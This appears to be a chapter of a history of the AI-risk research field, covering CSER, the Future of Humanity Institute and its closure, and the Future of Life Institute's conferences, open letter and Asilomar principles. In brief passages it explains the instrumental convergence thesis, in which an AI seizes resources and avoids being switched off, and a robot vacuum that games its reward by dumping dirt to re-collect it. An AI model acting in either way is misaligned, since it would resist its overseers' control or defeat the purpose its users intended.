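The Cambridge centre grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to the Singularity Institute. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to become Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy and already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. Rees had written a book in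 2003 about how humanity might not survive the century. Price introduced him to Tallinn, and in November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the three men's plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Price said he wanted to give the subject "the prominence and academic respectability" it deserved.

Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn, but he thought that machines would probably match human intelligence at some point. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, and engineers would not face the same limits. He asked doubters which step in evolution, from fish to early mammals to people, no machine could ever copy. The question is a good answer to people who say that human-level AI is impossible, but it doesn't show when such AI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous.

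The founders limited the centre to dangers from human technology because they thought natural ones were better studied and probably smaller. Baum (2026) has since argued that natural catastrophes may be more likely than earlier studies estimated. Price found that serious scholars disagreed about which technologies to fear. A Cambridge zoologist told him that designer bacteria were the main danger and that the risk from AI seemed far-fetched.

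CSER had famous supporters before it had researchers. Baum observed that its founders were using the "Cambridge brand" to bring important people together and attract attention. When Carl Shulman described the field to GiveWell in September 2013, the centre had a board and one employee, shared with Oxford, and was applying for grants to hire more.

### Why so few people worked on it

Price compared humanity to "a very large and poorly organized committee" in charge of a fast vehicle, with all the children in the back. The founders believed that people were neglecting the gravest risks, which is plausible given the incentives people face.

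A minister might spend money to prevent a disaster that has a one in ten thousand chance of happening each year. She would almost certainly leave office with nothing to show for it, because voters cannot tell a disaster she prevented from one that was never coming. If the disaster would be global, her country pays the whole cost of prevention and gets only part of the benefit, so every government would rather leave the job to another. Relatives demand new rules after a plane crash, but no one would be left to demand them after an extinction. The people who would gain most from prevention have not been born and cannot vote or pay.

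Another reason for scholars to stay away is the subject's reputation. Price thought it sounded like science fiction, and that serious people might avoid it just for that, however large the risks were. A young researcher who needs a permanent job is unlikely to be the first to take it up.

Funding was also scarce. Shulman told GiveWell in 2013 that no major philanthropist seemed to be giving to prevent global catastrophes mainly for the sake of future generations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

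The argument does not fit every risk. A large asteroid impact would be rare, global and irreversible, yet campaigners persuaded governments to spend money on asteroids. Shulman thought this worked because the method was already known and bad policy could not make an impact more likely. Governments also spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear risks. Neglect better describes the risks of new technologies, where nobody yet knows what to do and no government department is responsible.

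Neglect also does not prove that more research would help. Baum said in 2013 that it was not yet clear whether studying catastrophic risks together would be useful, but that it was worth trying to find out. Shulman added that people who believe a risk is large are more likely to write about it, so the published estimates are probably too high. A university could in principle correct for this by making worried researchers answer to colleagues who were not worried.

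### What Oxford's name could do

Being part of Oxford gave Bostrom's institute a reputation it could not have earned in its first years. The university school that managed Martin's money pressed its researchers to explain what practical effect their work could have, and it helped pay for outreach to policymakers. At least eight of the institute's staff eventually spoke to the British parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

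The institute also offered gifted people unusual jobs, with no teaching and less and less pressure to publish in journals. Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, helped found *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members took up existential risk as a cause, and many later gave money to AI safety or worked on it.

AI researchers came to Oxford too. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at the institute's conference in January 2011, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, gave the main address at another in 2013.

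In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, whose chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). His case rests on two claims that he had already defended in an academic paper. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, much as Yudkowsky had concluded a decade earlier. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that very different goals call for many of the same steps. Whether a machine is trying to cure malaria or make paperclips, it will do better with more computers and energy, and it will fail if someone switches it off. So even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could have reason to seize resources that people need to live. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that manages a factory turns the Earth into paperclips.

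GiveWell's staff called the book the most detailed argument for a particular danger from AI, but they did not accept all of it. They repeated Karnofsky's point that more limited systems might transform the world before anyone built a dangerous agent. Progress might also be gradual, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching strong players to beating everyone. GiveWell thought many published critics missed the argument because they attacked the idea of conscious machines that hate people. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who worked at the institute and had moved from nanotechnology to AI, raised a more relevant objection. He argued that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from many specialised services, without building a single agent with goals of its own.

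*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. By the end of 2015, Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI to build advanced AI themselves. According to GiveWell, mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the risk before 2015. Some also doubted that AI safety was a science, and the institute's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences.

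The book's influence is hard to separate from that of the rapid progress in AI during the same years. The institute's influence through its staff is easier to trace. Jan Leike worked there before he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. AI companies now use the method to train their chatbots. The institute also ran early surveys of when AI experts expected human-level AI, and in 2017 it hired the political scientist Allan Dafoe to start a programme on AI governance. It organised the workshop that led to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

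### The closure

The success of *Superintelligence* brought in much more money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift came from the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. But the institute could not spend much of it, because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them.

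The institute's staff had complained about the university's rules for years. They found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic career. Once, after the funder and the university had approved a small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. The staff called this amount of work "one Oxford". During the pandemic, a donor offered to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the project's leader wanted to hire outside software engineers, and accepting the grant proved too difficult.

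The faculty also had many small complaints. Ough reports that it criticised the institute's staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using Gmail instead of the university's email, and that the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the institute before he became CSER's first executive director, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By then the institute was larger than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Bostrom's researchers valued ideas that might improve the world, rather than the papers in prestigious journals that the faculty valued.

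In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but the appeal was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote to Bostrom that Bostrom delegated poorly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. Dafoe's governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

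In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He published it because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues, who were trying to find out whether the institute had a future. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it considered his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

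In a closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" for its closure. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. In public it said only that it regularly reviews how to organise its research, and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to speak to Ough. Most of what is known about the faculty's view therefore comes from the institute's former staff. Slow administration was probably not the whole cause, because the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty, was still open when Bostrom's institute closed.

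### What the staff learned

Sandberg advises anyone who wants to repeat the experiment to work on important topics before they become fashionable. Researchers need time for this, so he thinks long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large grant. He also recommends hiring from many disciplines, ignoring credentials where possible, and looking for administrators who understand the research.

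He also lists failures. The institute put too little effort into university politics, and its messages to other parts of Oxford often caused offence or confusion that its staff had not foreseen. It also kept the informal structure of a small group after growing to about 40 people. The institute never managed to give organisational politics little weight without ignoring the politics of the university, yet his recipe for a successor still tells researchers to do both.

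Sandberg also recommends contracts of two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. The institute extended only about 30 per cent of these contracts. The short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but they also meant a hiring freeze could empty the institute within a few years.

The other two bodies were still active in 2026. CSER belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, but its position is not secure. When its director left for Columbia University, the centre advertised a one-year post and said that a permanent one would depend on the success of its new master's degree (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Director (Fixed term)*, 2024). S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, took over in March 2025.

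GCRI avoided a university's rules but never grew large. It finished 2024 with its smallest team ever, according to its *New Website At gcri.org*, after Barrett took a job in the US government. Baum still publishes regularly, but he has come to doubt the strategy that he and many of his colleagues followed. In July 2026 he wrote that experts who give politically neutral advice straight to officials leave out ordinary citizens, so nobody is ready to push back when the officials go wrong. He now wants experts to help citizens organise, as campaigners against nuclear weapons did in the 1980s.

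## 2014–2017: the Future of Life Institute and the search for agreement among AI researchers

By 2014 philosophers, cosmologists and a few rich donors had taken an interest in the dangers of AI, but most AI researchers had not. Some thought the subject was science fiction. Others feared that talking about it would damage their field's reputation. The founders of the Future of Life Institute wanted to involve these researchers by finding work they could all agree was worth doing, even if they never agreed on how large the danger was.

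### A volunteer group near Harvard and MIT

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the founding of the institute and described it in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to the study guide SuperSummary, a trip to the London Science Museum affected him deeply, and he wanted the institute to help people avoid catastrophes such as nuclear war or an AI with the wrong goals. While he was promoting an earlier book, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, had visited MIRI and asked how he could help. Someone there recalled suggesting something much more modest than a new organisation with a famous board.

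The couple's co-founders were Viktoriya Krakovna, a student at Harvard, Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist in California, and Jaan Tallinn, who had already helped to found CSER in Cambridge. They launched the institute at MIT on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists personal genetics, synthetic biology, autonomous weapons and long-term AI among the topics. The first mission statement, which appears in CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), does not mention AI.

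In June 2014 Krakovna introduced the institute to LessWrong readers. It had no paid staff, and Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, had provided its first funding. Local scientists and LessWrong readers met to brainstorm, and smaller groups then worked on particular projects. Their ideas ranged from improving Wikipedia's articles on existential risk to getting AI researchers to write safety guidelines.

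Krakovna called MIRI and the Oxford and Cambridge institutes "sister" organisations, and a reader asked what the Future of Life Institute would do differently. She answered that MIRI had just decided to leave outreach to others, and that Oxford and Cambridge focused more on research. Her group was well placed for outreach because it had many volunteers and could invite Harvard and MIT researchers to its meetings.

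The institute's scientific advisory board included Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the geneticist George Church and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. When a reader asked why Freeman was on a scientific board, Krakovna said that he was an experienced science communicator. She also said that the board was not just for prestige, since its local members came to the meetings.

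Another reader objected that the institute seemed to promote its sister organisations' conclusions without doing research of its own, and said that four organisations with such close ties ought to debate one another. Krakovna asked what the reader expected them to disagree about. The reader didn't know, but doubted that intelligent people who thought about AI for themselves would all agree with MIRI. The reader also asked whether the institute would work with people who disagreed.

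This was a fair worry, because Tallinn had helped to found two of the four organisations and gave money to a third. When someone else suggested that the institute pursue research that MIRI had neglected, Krakovna replied that it was too early to narrow the institute's scope, and that it might take up strategic questions that complemented MIRI's work. Such research would not show whether MIRI was right, but the institute soon started inviting people who thought MIRI was wrong, beginning with its first conference.

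### How Tegmark saw the dispute

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark divides experts into three camps. *Digital utopians* expect superintelligence this century and welcome it. *Techno-sceptics* think it is so far away that worrying about it now is silly. Members of the *beneficial-AI movement* think it might come this century and that people will have to work for a good outcome. Tegmark belonged to the last camp and wanted it to grow. He hoped researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and start on research that would be useful in any case.

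He also thought that much of the arguing came from misunderstanding. The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* separates real controversies from "pseudo-controversies" in which people talk past each other. The real controversies include whether human-level AI will arrive and whether people should welcome it. If one person says that AI could be dangerous and another replies that robots will never hate us, they are talking past each other, because AI could be dangerous without hating anyone.

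Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, lists eight "ill-informed" views that he thought were drowning out the discussion. He begins with scaremongering by journalists, whose articles about AI always seemed to include a picture of an armed robot. Another view is that advanced AI is impossible. Tegmark answers that a brain is a collection of particles arranged to work as a computer, and that no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. Another is that advanced AI won't come in our lifetime. He answers that most of the AI researchers at the institute's first conference put the odds of human-level AI in their lifetime above 50 per cent.

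Three more views concern whether a machine could do any harm. The first is that machines can't control humans, but humans control tigers because humans are smarter. The second is that machines have no goals, but programmers already give goals to many AI systems. The third is that AI isn't malevolent. Tegmark agrees, but points out that people can flood an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. The last two views are that humans deserve to be replaced and that people who worry about AI don't understand computers, a claim that made the researchers at the conference laugh.

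Some of these answers are better than others. The argument from physics shows that machines could in principle be more intelligent than people, but it doesn't help predict when that might happen. Researchers who accept an invitation to a conference on the future of AI are also more likely than their colleagues to expect dramatic changes from it. Sceptics who find their own opinion on a list of ill-informed views may not feel welcome to discuss it.

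Tegmark also left out the objection that would matter most a few years later, which was that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. His list was suited to a dispute among AI researchers about what machines might one day do.

### Puerto Rico

The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and the rules, which excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing another person's talk or remarks without permission. This allowed researchers whose colleagues laughed at AI safety to admit they were worried, and sceptics to concede points without press coverage. The Pugwash scientists had met in private for similar reasons.

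AI researchers also did much of the inviting. Nine of the 11 people on the scientific committee worked in AI, including DeepMind's three founders, as well as Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who together wrote the leading textbook. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Tallinn, CSER and the institute paid for the meeting.

Saturday began with a morning of overview talks, followed by the first session on a single theme, the economy. People who disagreed about superintelligence could still discuss what automation would do to jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed whether and how anyone would build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about what such machines would do, or whether they would have goals, for the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", which had talks by Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, Tallinn and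 the computer scientist Bart Selman. The conference ended on Monday with law and ethics. On both full days the organisers kept more than two hours free after lunch for small groups to meet on the beach.

Nearly 80 people appear in the group photograph. Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky's idea of a sudden takeoff in 2008, sat on the economics panel, so the institute had invited people who disagreed with MIRI. But at least 17 attendees belonged to the institute or one of its three sister organisations. Two of the best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, were not in the photograph or on the programme.

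### The letter and the headlines

On 11 January 2015 the institute released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 signatories at that point. By the autumn more than 8,000 people had signed, and the total on the institute's website later passed 11,000.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and cheerful. The signatories recall recent successes in speech recognition and translation and suggest that AI might help to end disease and poverty. They ask for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They mention "potential pitfalls" but never use the words "risk", "danger", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

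Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked who would want AI to be harmful and explained why he had still signed a call for it to be beneficial. AI researchers, like researchers in many other fields, had traditionally concentrated on making their technology work, without asking what it was for.

Tegmark complained that within a day journalists had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* was closer to the text, but its headline named two famous men who were not AI researchers and changed "pitfalls" to "dangers". A writer at *Popular Science*, annoyed by this sort of coverage, replied with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in which he describes the institute's letter as "not ominous at all" and the BBC's headline as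 a falsehood.

The journalists misreported the letter, but they were partly right about the people behind it. Hawking had already said that AI could end humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had signed, and the institute's purpose was to reduce existential risk. The founders had written a text that researchers could sign without sharing their fears, and then let celebrities sign it too. The founders also enjoyed the attention. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists the BBC and CNET, which the *Popular Science* writer had also criticized, among the outlets around the world that had featured the letter.

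The letter's mild wording attracted AI researchers. LeCun signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two other pioneers of the neural networks behind the recent progress. So did Ben Goertzel, who had attacked MIRI's arguments in 2010, and Oren Etzioni, the head of a research institute in Seattle. In 2016 Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away wasn't worth attention. Signing the letter had committed him and many others to very little. It showed that researchers would publicly support work on safety, but not how many of them thought AI might be catastrophic.

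### A research programme for both sides

Along with the letter, the institute published a much longer list of research topics. The journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), begins with short-term questions. Which jobs will machines take over, and in what order? If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, would their makers face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths? Could a ban on autonomous weapons define "autonomous" precisely enough to be enforceable?

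For computer scientists, Russell and his colleagues divide the problem into four parts:

1. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
2. *Validity* means making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't also do something its makers never wanted.
3. *Security* means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system.
4. *Control* means letting people step in after the system has started to run.

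The difference between the first two is important. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong thing to ask for. For example, if a programmer asks a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, when they should have asked for a clean floor, and the robot can empty its own container, it will do best by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again, forever.

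No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "what we really want" to compare ψ with. Yudkowsky had been writing about the same problem since 2001, but a programmer who had never thought about superintelligence would recognise it from ordinary software.

The long-term part of the article returns to verification, this time for systems that can rewrite themselves. Russell and his colleagues point out that Gödel's theorem is an obstacle when such a system tries to prove that a successor of the same kind is trustworthy. MIRI had begun working on this problem in 2012. The Future of Life Institute listed it as one of dozens of research topics, which also included labour economics and traffic law.

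"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely, and the paper argues that a small chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future likewise justifies a modest amount of research. It adds that experts are bad at ruling things out. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

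The comparison with fire insurance is a good argument for a small budget, but it gets weaker as the budget grows. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and pay out when one does, whereas in 2015 nobody knew the odds of an AI disaster or whether research begun that early would help prevent one.

### Musk's ten million dollars

In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, about ten times what MIRI or Bostrom's institute spent in a year. GiveWell noted that the money was to be regranted to researchers rather than spent on the Future of Life Institute's own work. In the first round, the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

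Two years later many of the recipients presented their work at a workshop in California. The programme appears in Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, and shows roughly what the money paid for.

| Topic | Main question | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | How can a machine work out what people want? | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Francesca Rossi (IBM and Padua), Vincent Conitzer (Duke) |
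| Verification and self-modification | Can anyone prove that a system will stay safe, even if it changes itself? | Bart Selman (Cornell), Stefano Ermon (Stanford), Andrew Critch (Berkeley and MIRI) |
| Control and uncertainty | How can a system recognise what it doesn't know? | Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), Percy Liang (Stanford) |
| Governance and ethics | What rules should apply to AI, and who should make them? | Nick Bostrom (Oxford), Moshe Vardi (Rice), Peter Asaro (New School) |
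| Education | How should people train for safety research? | Anna Salamon (Center for Applied Rationality), Paul Christiano (OpenAI) |

The grants made AI safety much more respectable. Dietterich was president of the main association of AI researchers when he signed the letter, and Veloso and Vardi were eminent computer scientists who had no need to associate themselves with an unusual cause. Once such people had grants in the field, a doctoral student could choose it without seeming eccentric. But several grants went to people already in the small community around MIRI and Oxford, including Bostrom, Salamon and MIRI's Katja Grace.

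It is harder to say whether this made any AI system safer. Some of the recipients would probably have done similar research anyway. In June 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues published the method of training from human feedback that AI companies later used for their chatbots. Four of the six had attended the institute's events in California that January. But OpenAI and DeepMind paid their salaries, and most of them already knew each other, so the institute deserves at most a little of the credit.

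### The sceptics reply

In December 2015, researchers debated the risks at a symposium alongside the main conference on machine learning. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. LeCun argued that people do bad things to each other because of basic instincts that machines wouldn't have, and he saw no reason to give them an instinct for self-preservation. Shane Legg of DeepMind replied that it was better to prepare early than to look for answers once people needed them.

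Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a better reply to LeCun's point than the one on Tegmark's list, which was only that machines can have goals. A machine needs no instinct to work out that it can't reach its goal once it is switched off. In 2015, it was still an open question whether real AI systems would reason this way.

Conn (2015), who reported on the symposium for the institute in *The AI Wars*, was encouraged. She wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, and that they now mostly disagreed about when to start working on it, rather than whether to. Ng had said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it. But a researcher who thinks the right time to start is several decades away can accept the principle without doing any of the work.

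Other critics thought the institute was doing damage. In the same month Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused people such as Musk and Bill Gates of "Luddite-induced paranoia" that could hold back innovation. He also objected to the campaign against autonomous weapons, which thousands of AI researchers had supported in a second open letter that July. ITIF (2016) later argued that myths about AI could create fears that would slow technical progress and so hurt the economy.

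Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that if Musk, Gates and Alan Turing were all Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They argued that the debate had not frightened off investors, who had put more money into AI than ever before while it was going on. They added that biology and chemistry had flourished after governments banned biological and chemical weapons. They said the aim was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue, because accidents would turn the public against it.

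Russell and Tegmark were right about the money. Their promise has held up less well, since the institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. I don't think this shows they were insincere in 2015, when the systems were much weaker and the institute still hoped to persuade the companies. But Atkinson had seen that people who believe a technology could be catastrophic may eventually want to slow it down.

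### Twenty-three principles

By January 2017 the institute could attract many of the leading people in AI. That month it held its second conference, at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975. The list of participants has more than 150 names, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni came this time, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors.

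The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers tried to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision for AI. They read existing reports on AI, made a long list of opinions about how people should manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. Before the conference they asked the participants for changes and additions, and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

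The 90 per cent threshold was high, but it applied to each principle separately. If exactly one participant in ten had rejected each of the 23 principles, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of them, and possibly nobody would have accepted the whole list. Any group of more than 10 per cent of participants could also veto a principle, so a principle that would have been expensive or time-consuming for some of the companies had little chance of passing.

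The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts, the first of which contains five principles about research. Under these principles, researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence rather than "undirected intelligence", and investors in AI should also fund research on its safe use. Researchers and developers should build a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency, and teams should cooperate so that none cuts corners on safety to get ahead. Conn wrote in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that all the other principles derive from the one about the goal of research.

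The next 13 cover ethical issues, including privacy, shared prosperity, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five are about the long term. Under these, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and put strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This was progress for the founders, who had kept the word "superintelligence" out of their letter two years earlier. Now at least nine in ten of the AI researchers, executives and scholars in the room had endorsed a principle about it.

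Even so, researchers interpreted the same principle very differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed that nobody should make unjustified assumptions about the limits of AI. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because he thought AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as people do in cryptography.

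The wording is often too vague to settle a dispute. For example, it is unclear whether a company has cut corners if it releases a model after two weeks of safety tests because a rival is about to release one. The participants didn't say how much testing is enough, who should judge, or what should happen to a company that does too little. No public agency had the kind of power over Google or Facebook that the National Institutes of Health had over the biologists of 1975.

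Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, raised another difficulty in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, where he calls the meeting an attempt to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors and engineers have professional bodies that can expel members, but anyone with a computer can work on AI. The headline's mention of an "AI Apocalypse" also suggests that press coverage had changed little since 2015.

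The institute chose everyone who could vote. The participants included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, an arms expert from Human Rights Watch, and lawyers, economists and philosophers. But researchers, executives and donors far outnumbered people who could speak for the workers or citizens that AI would affect. Ng was the only speaker from a Chinese company. A different group might have approved something quite different on issues such as sharing the wealth that AI creates.

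The meeting needed the companies there, because an agreement to avoid a race means little without the competitors. But with them present, participants could not pass anything the companies strongly opposed. The Future of Life Institute later lost faith in this approach. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) accused the developers of the most capable models of working in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner", and in 2026 the institute held a meeting that left industry out.

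Other groups imitated the principles, and Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts more than a dozen sets of AI principles from other groups in the years that followed. In 2023, California's legislature took up a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles as "guiding values", and AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and doesn't require companies to do anything.

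### Can norms change researchers?

The institute's strategy relied on the idea that researchers would behave better if they saw safety as part of their job. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute developed the theory behind this strategy with the help of a grant from the Future of Life Institute. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to get researchers to choose safer designs. *Extrinsic* measures, such as laws and financial rewards, influence researchers who would rather do something else, while *intrinsic* measures make them want to choose the safer design.

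Most earlier writers had concentrated on laws and incentives, but Baum argues that these often succeed or fail because of how people feel about them. Dog owners mostly obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, although the police hardly ever enforce them. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because people would burn flags in protest. If AI researchers saw a safety rule as an insult from people who didn't understand their work, they might use their talent to get around it.

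Baum therefore recommends using respected messengers, appealing framing and social norms, and sometimes stigmatizing harmful work. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that campaigners could find allies among carmakers and armed forces, which want reliable AI and have money to spend on it. Campaigners could also stop describing AGI as a race, because a race implies that someone will win. They could treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and reassure them that safety won't threaten their jobs.

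They could also get researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, and remind them of that statement when they act otherwise. Psychologists call the discomfort that follows *cognitive dissonance*. Baum cites a 1992 experiment at a university swimming pool, where swimmers who signed an appeal for shorter showers and answered questions about their own water waste then took shorter showers than swimmers who had done neither.

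The institute had already done much of this. Russell was a respected messenger, "beneficial AI" was an appealing frame, and the letter and the principles were public commitments. But the reminders were missing. In the experiment, the researchers made the swimmers think about their own behaviour a few minutes before they showered. Nobody went back to remind the people who had endorsed the principle against racing each time their companies rushed out a product.

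Baum's evidence also comes mostly from other areas, such as environmental protection, because hardly anyone had studied how to influence AI researchers. His example of the dog owners is a law that works, and he doesn't claim that laws always backfire. His paper gives lawmakers a reason to win researchers' support for a rule where they can, but no reason to do without rules.

Belfield, who worked at CSER, describes two better tests of what norms can do. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. Within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That year about 50 researchers also said they would boycott a South Korean university, KAIST, over its work with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

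These campaigns succeeded partly because researchers shared a view about weapons, as Baum would have predicted. Belfield also points to the researchers' bargaining power. AI specialists were scarce, and some with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, so a company would struggle to replace those it lost. For Google's managers, the threat that employees might leave was an ordinary form of outside pressure. The campaigners' demands were also specific. Outsiders could see whether Google had renewed a contract, but not whether it had cut corners on safety.

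The principle against racing did much worse. Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Musk were all at Asilomar, and each later ran a company competing to build the most powerful AI. The money and prestige that would go to the winner outweighed friendly relations and shared principles. In a 2023 letter, the institute described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* contrasts that letter with the upbeat one of 2015.

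### A second division

As the institute gained support among AI researchers, it lost the support of some people who studied the effects of AI on society. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research wrote in the *New York Times* that worrying about superintelligence distracted from the sexism and racism that programmers were already building into AI systems. One of her examples was software that overestimated the risk that black defendants would commit another crime. She noted that the warnings of Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences.

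Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to settle the dispute before it got worse. He called the two sides *presentists* and *futurists* and tried to explain their motives. Many futurists believe that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born, and so give preventing extinction priority over almost any present harm. Baum found it ironic that the same belief in equality leads presentists to fight racial bias and some futurists to neglect it.

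He proposed that presentists and futurists stop arguing about dates and unite against researchers who develop AI for its own sake and leave the consequences to others. Together they could campaign for a norm that AI researchers are responsible for the effects of their work. They could also support technical research that makes any AI system more beneficial, and policies that help with both near and distant problems. He advised futurists to talk mostly about near-term AI, because officials and most researchers cared more about it.

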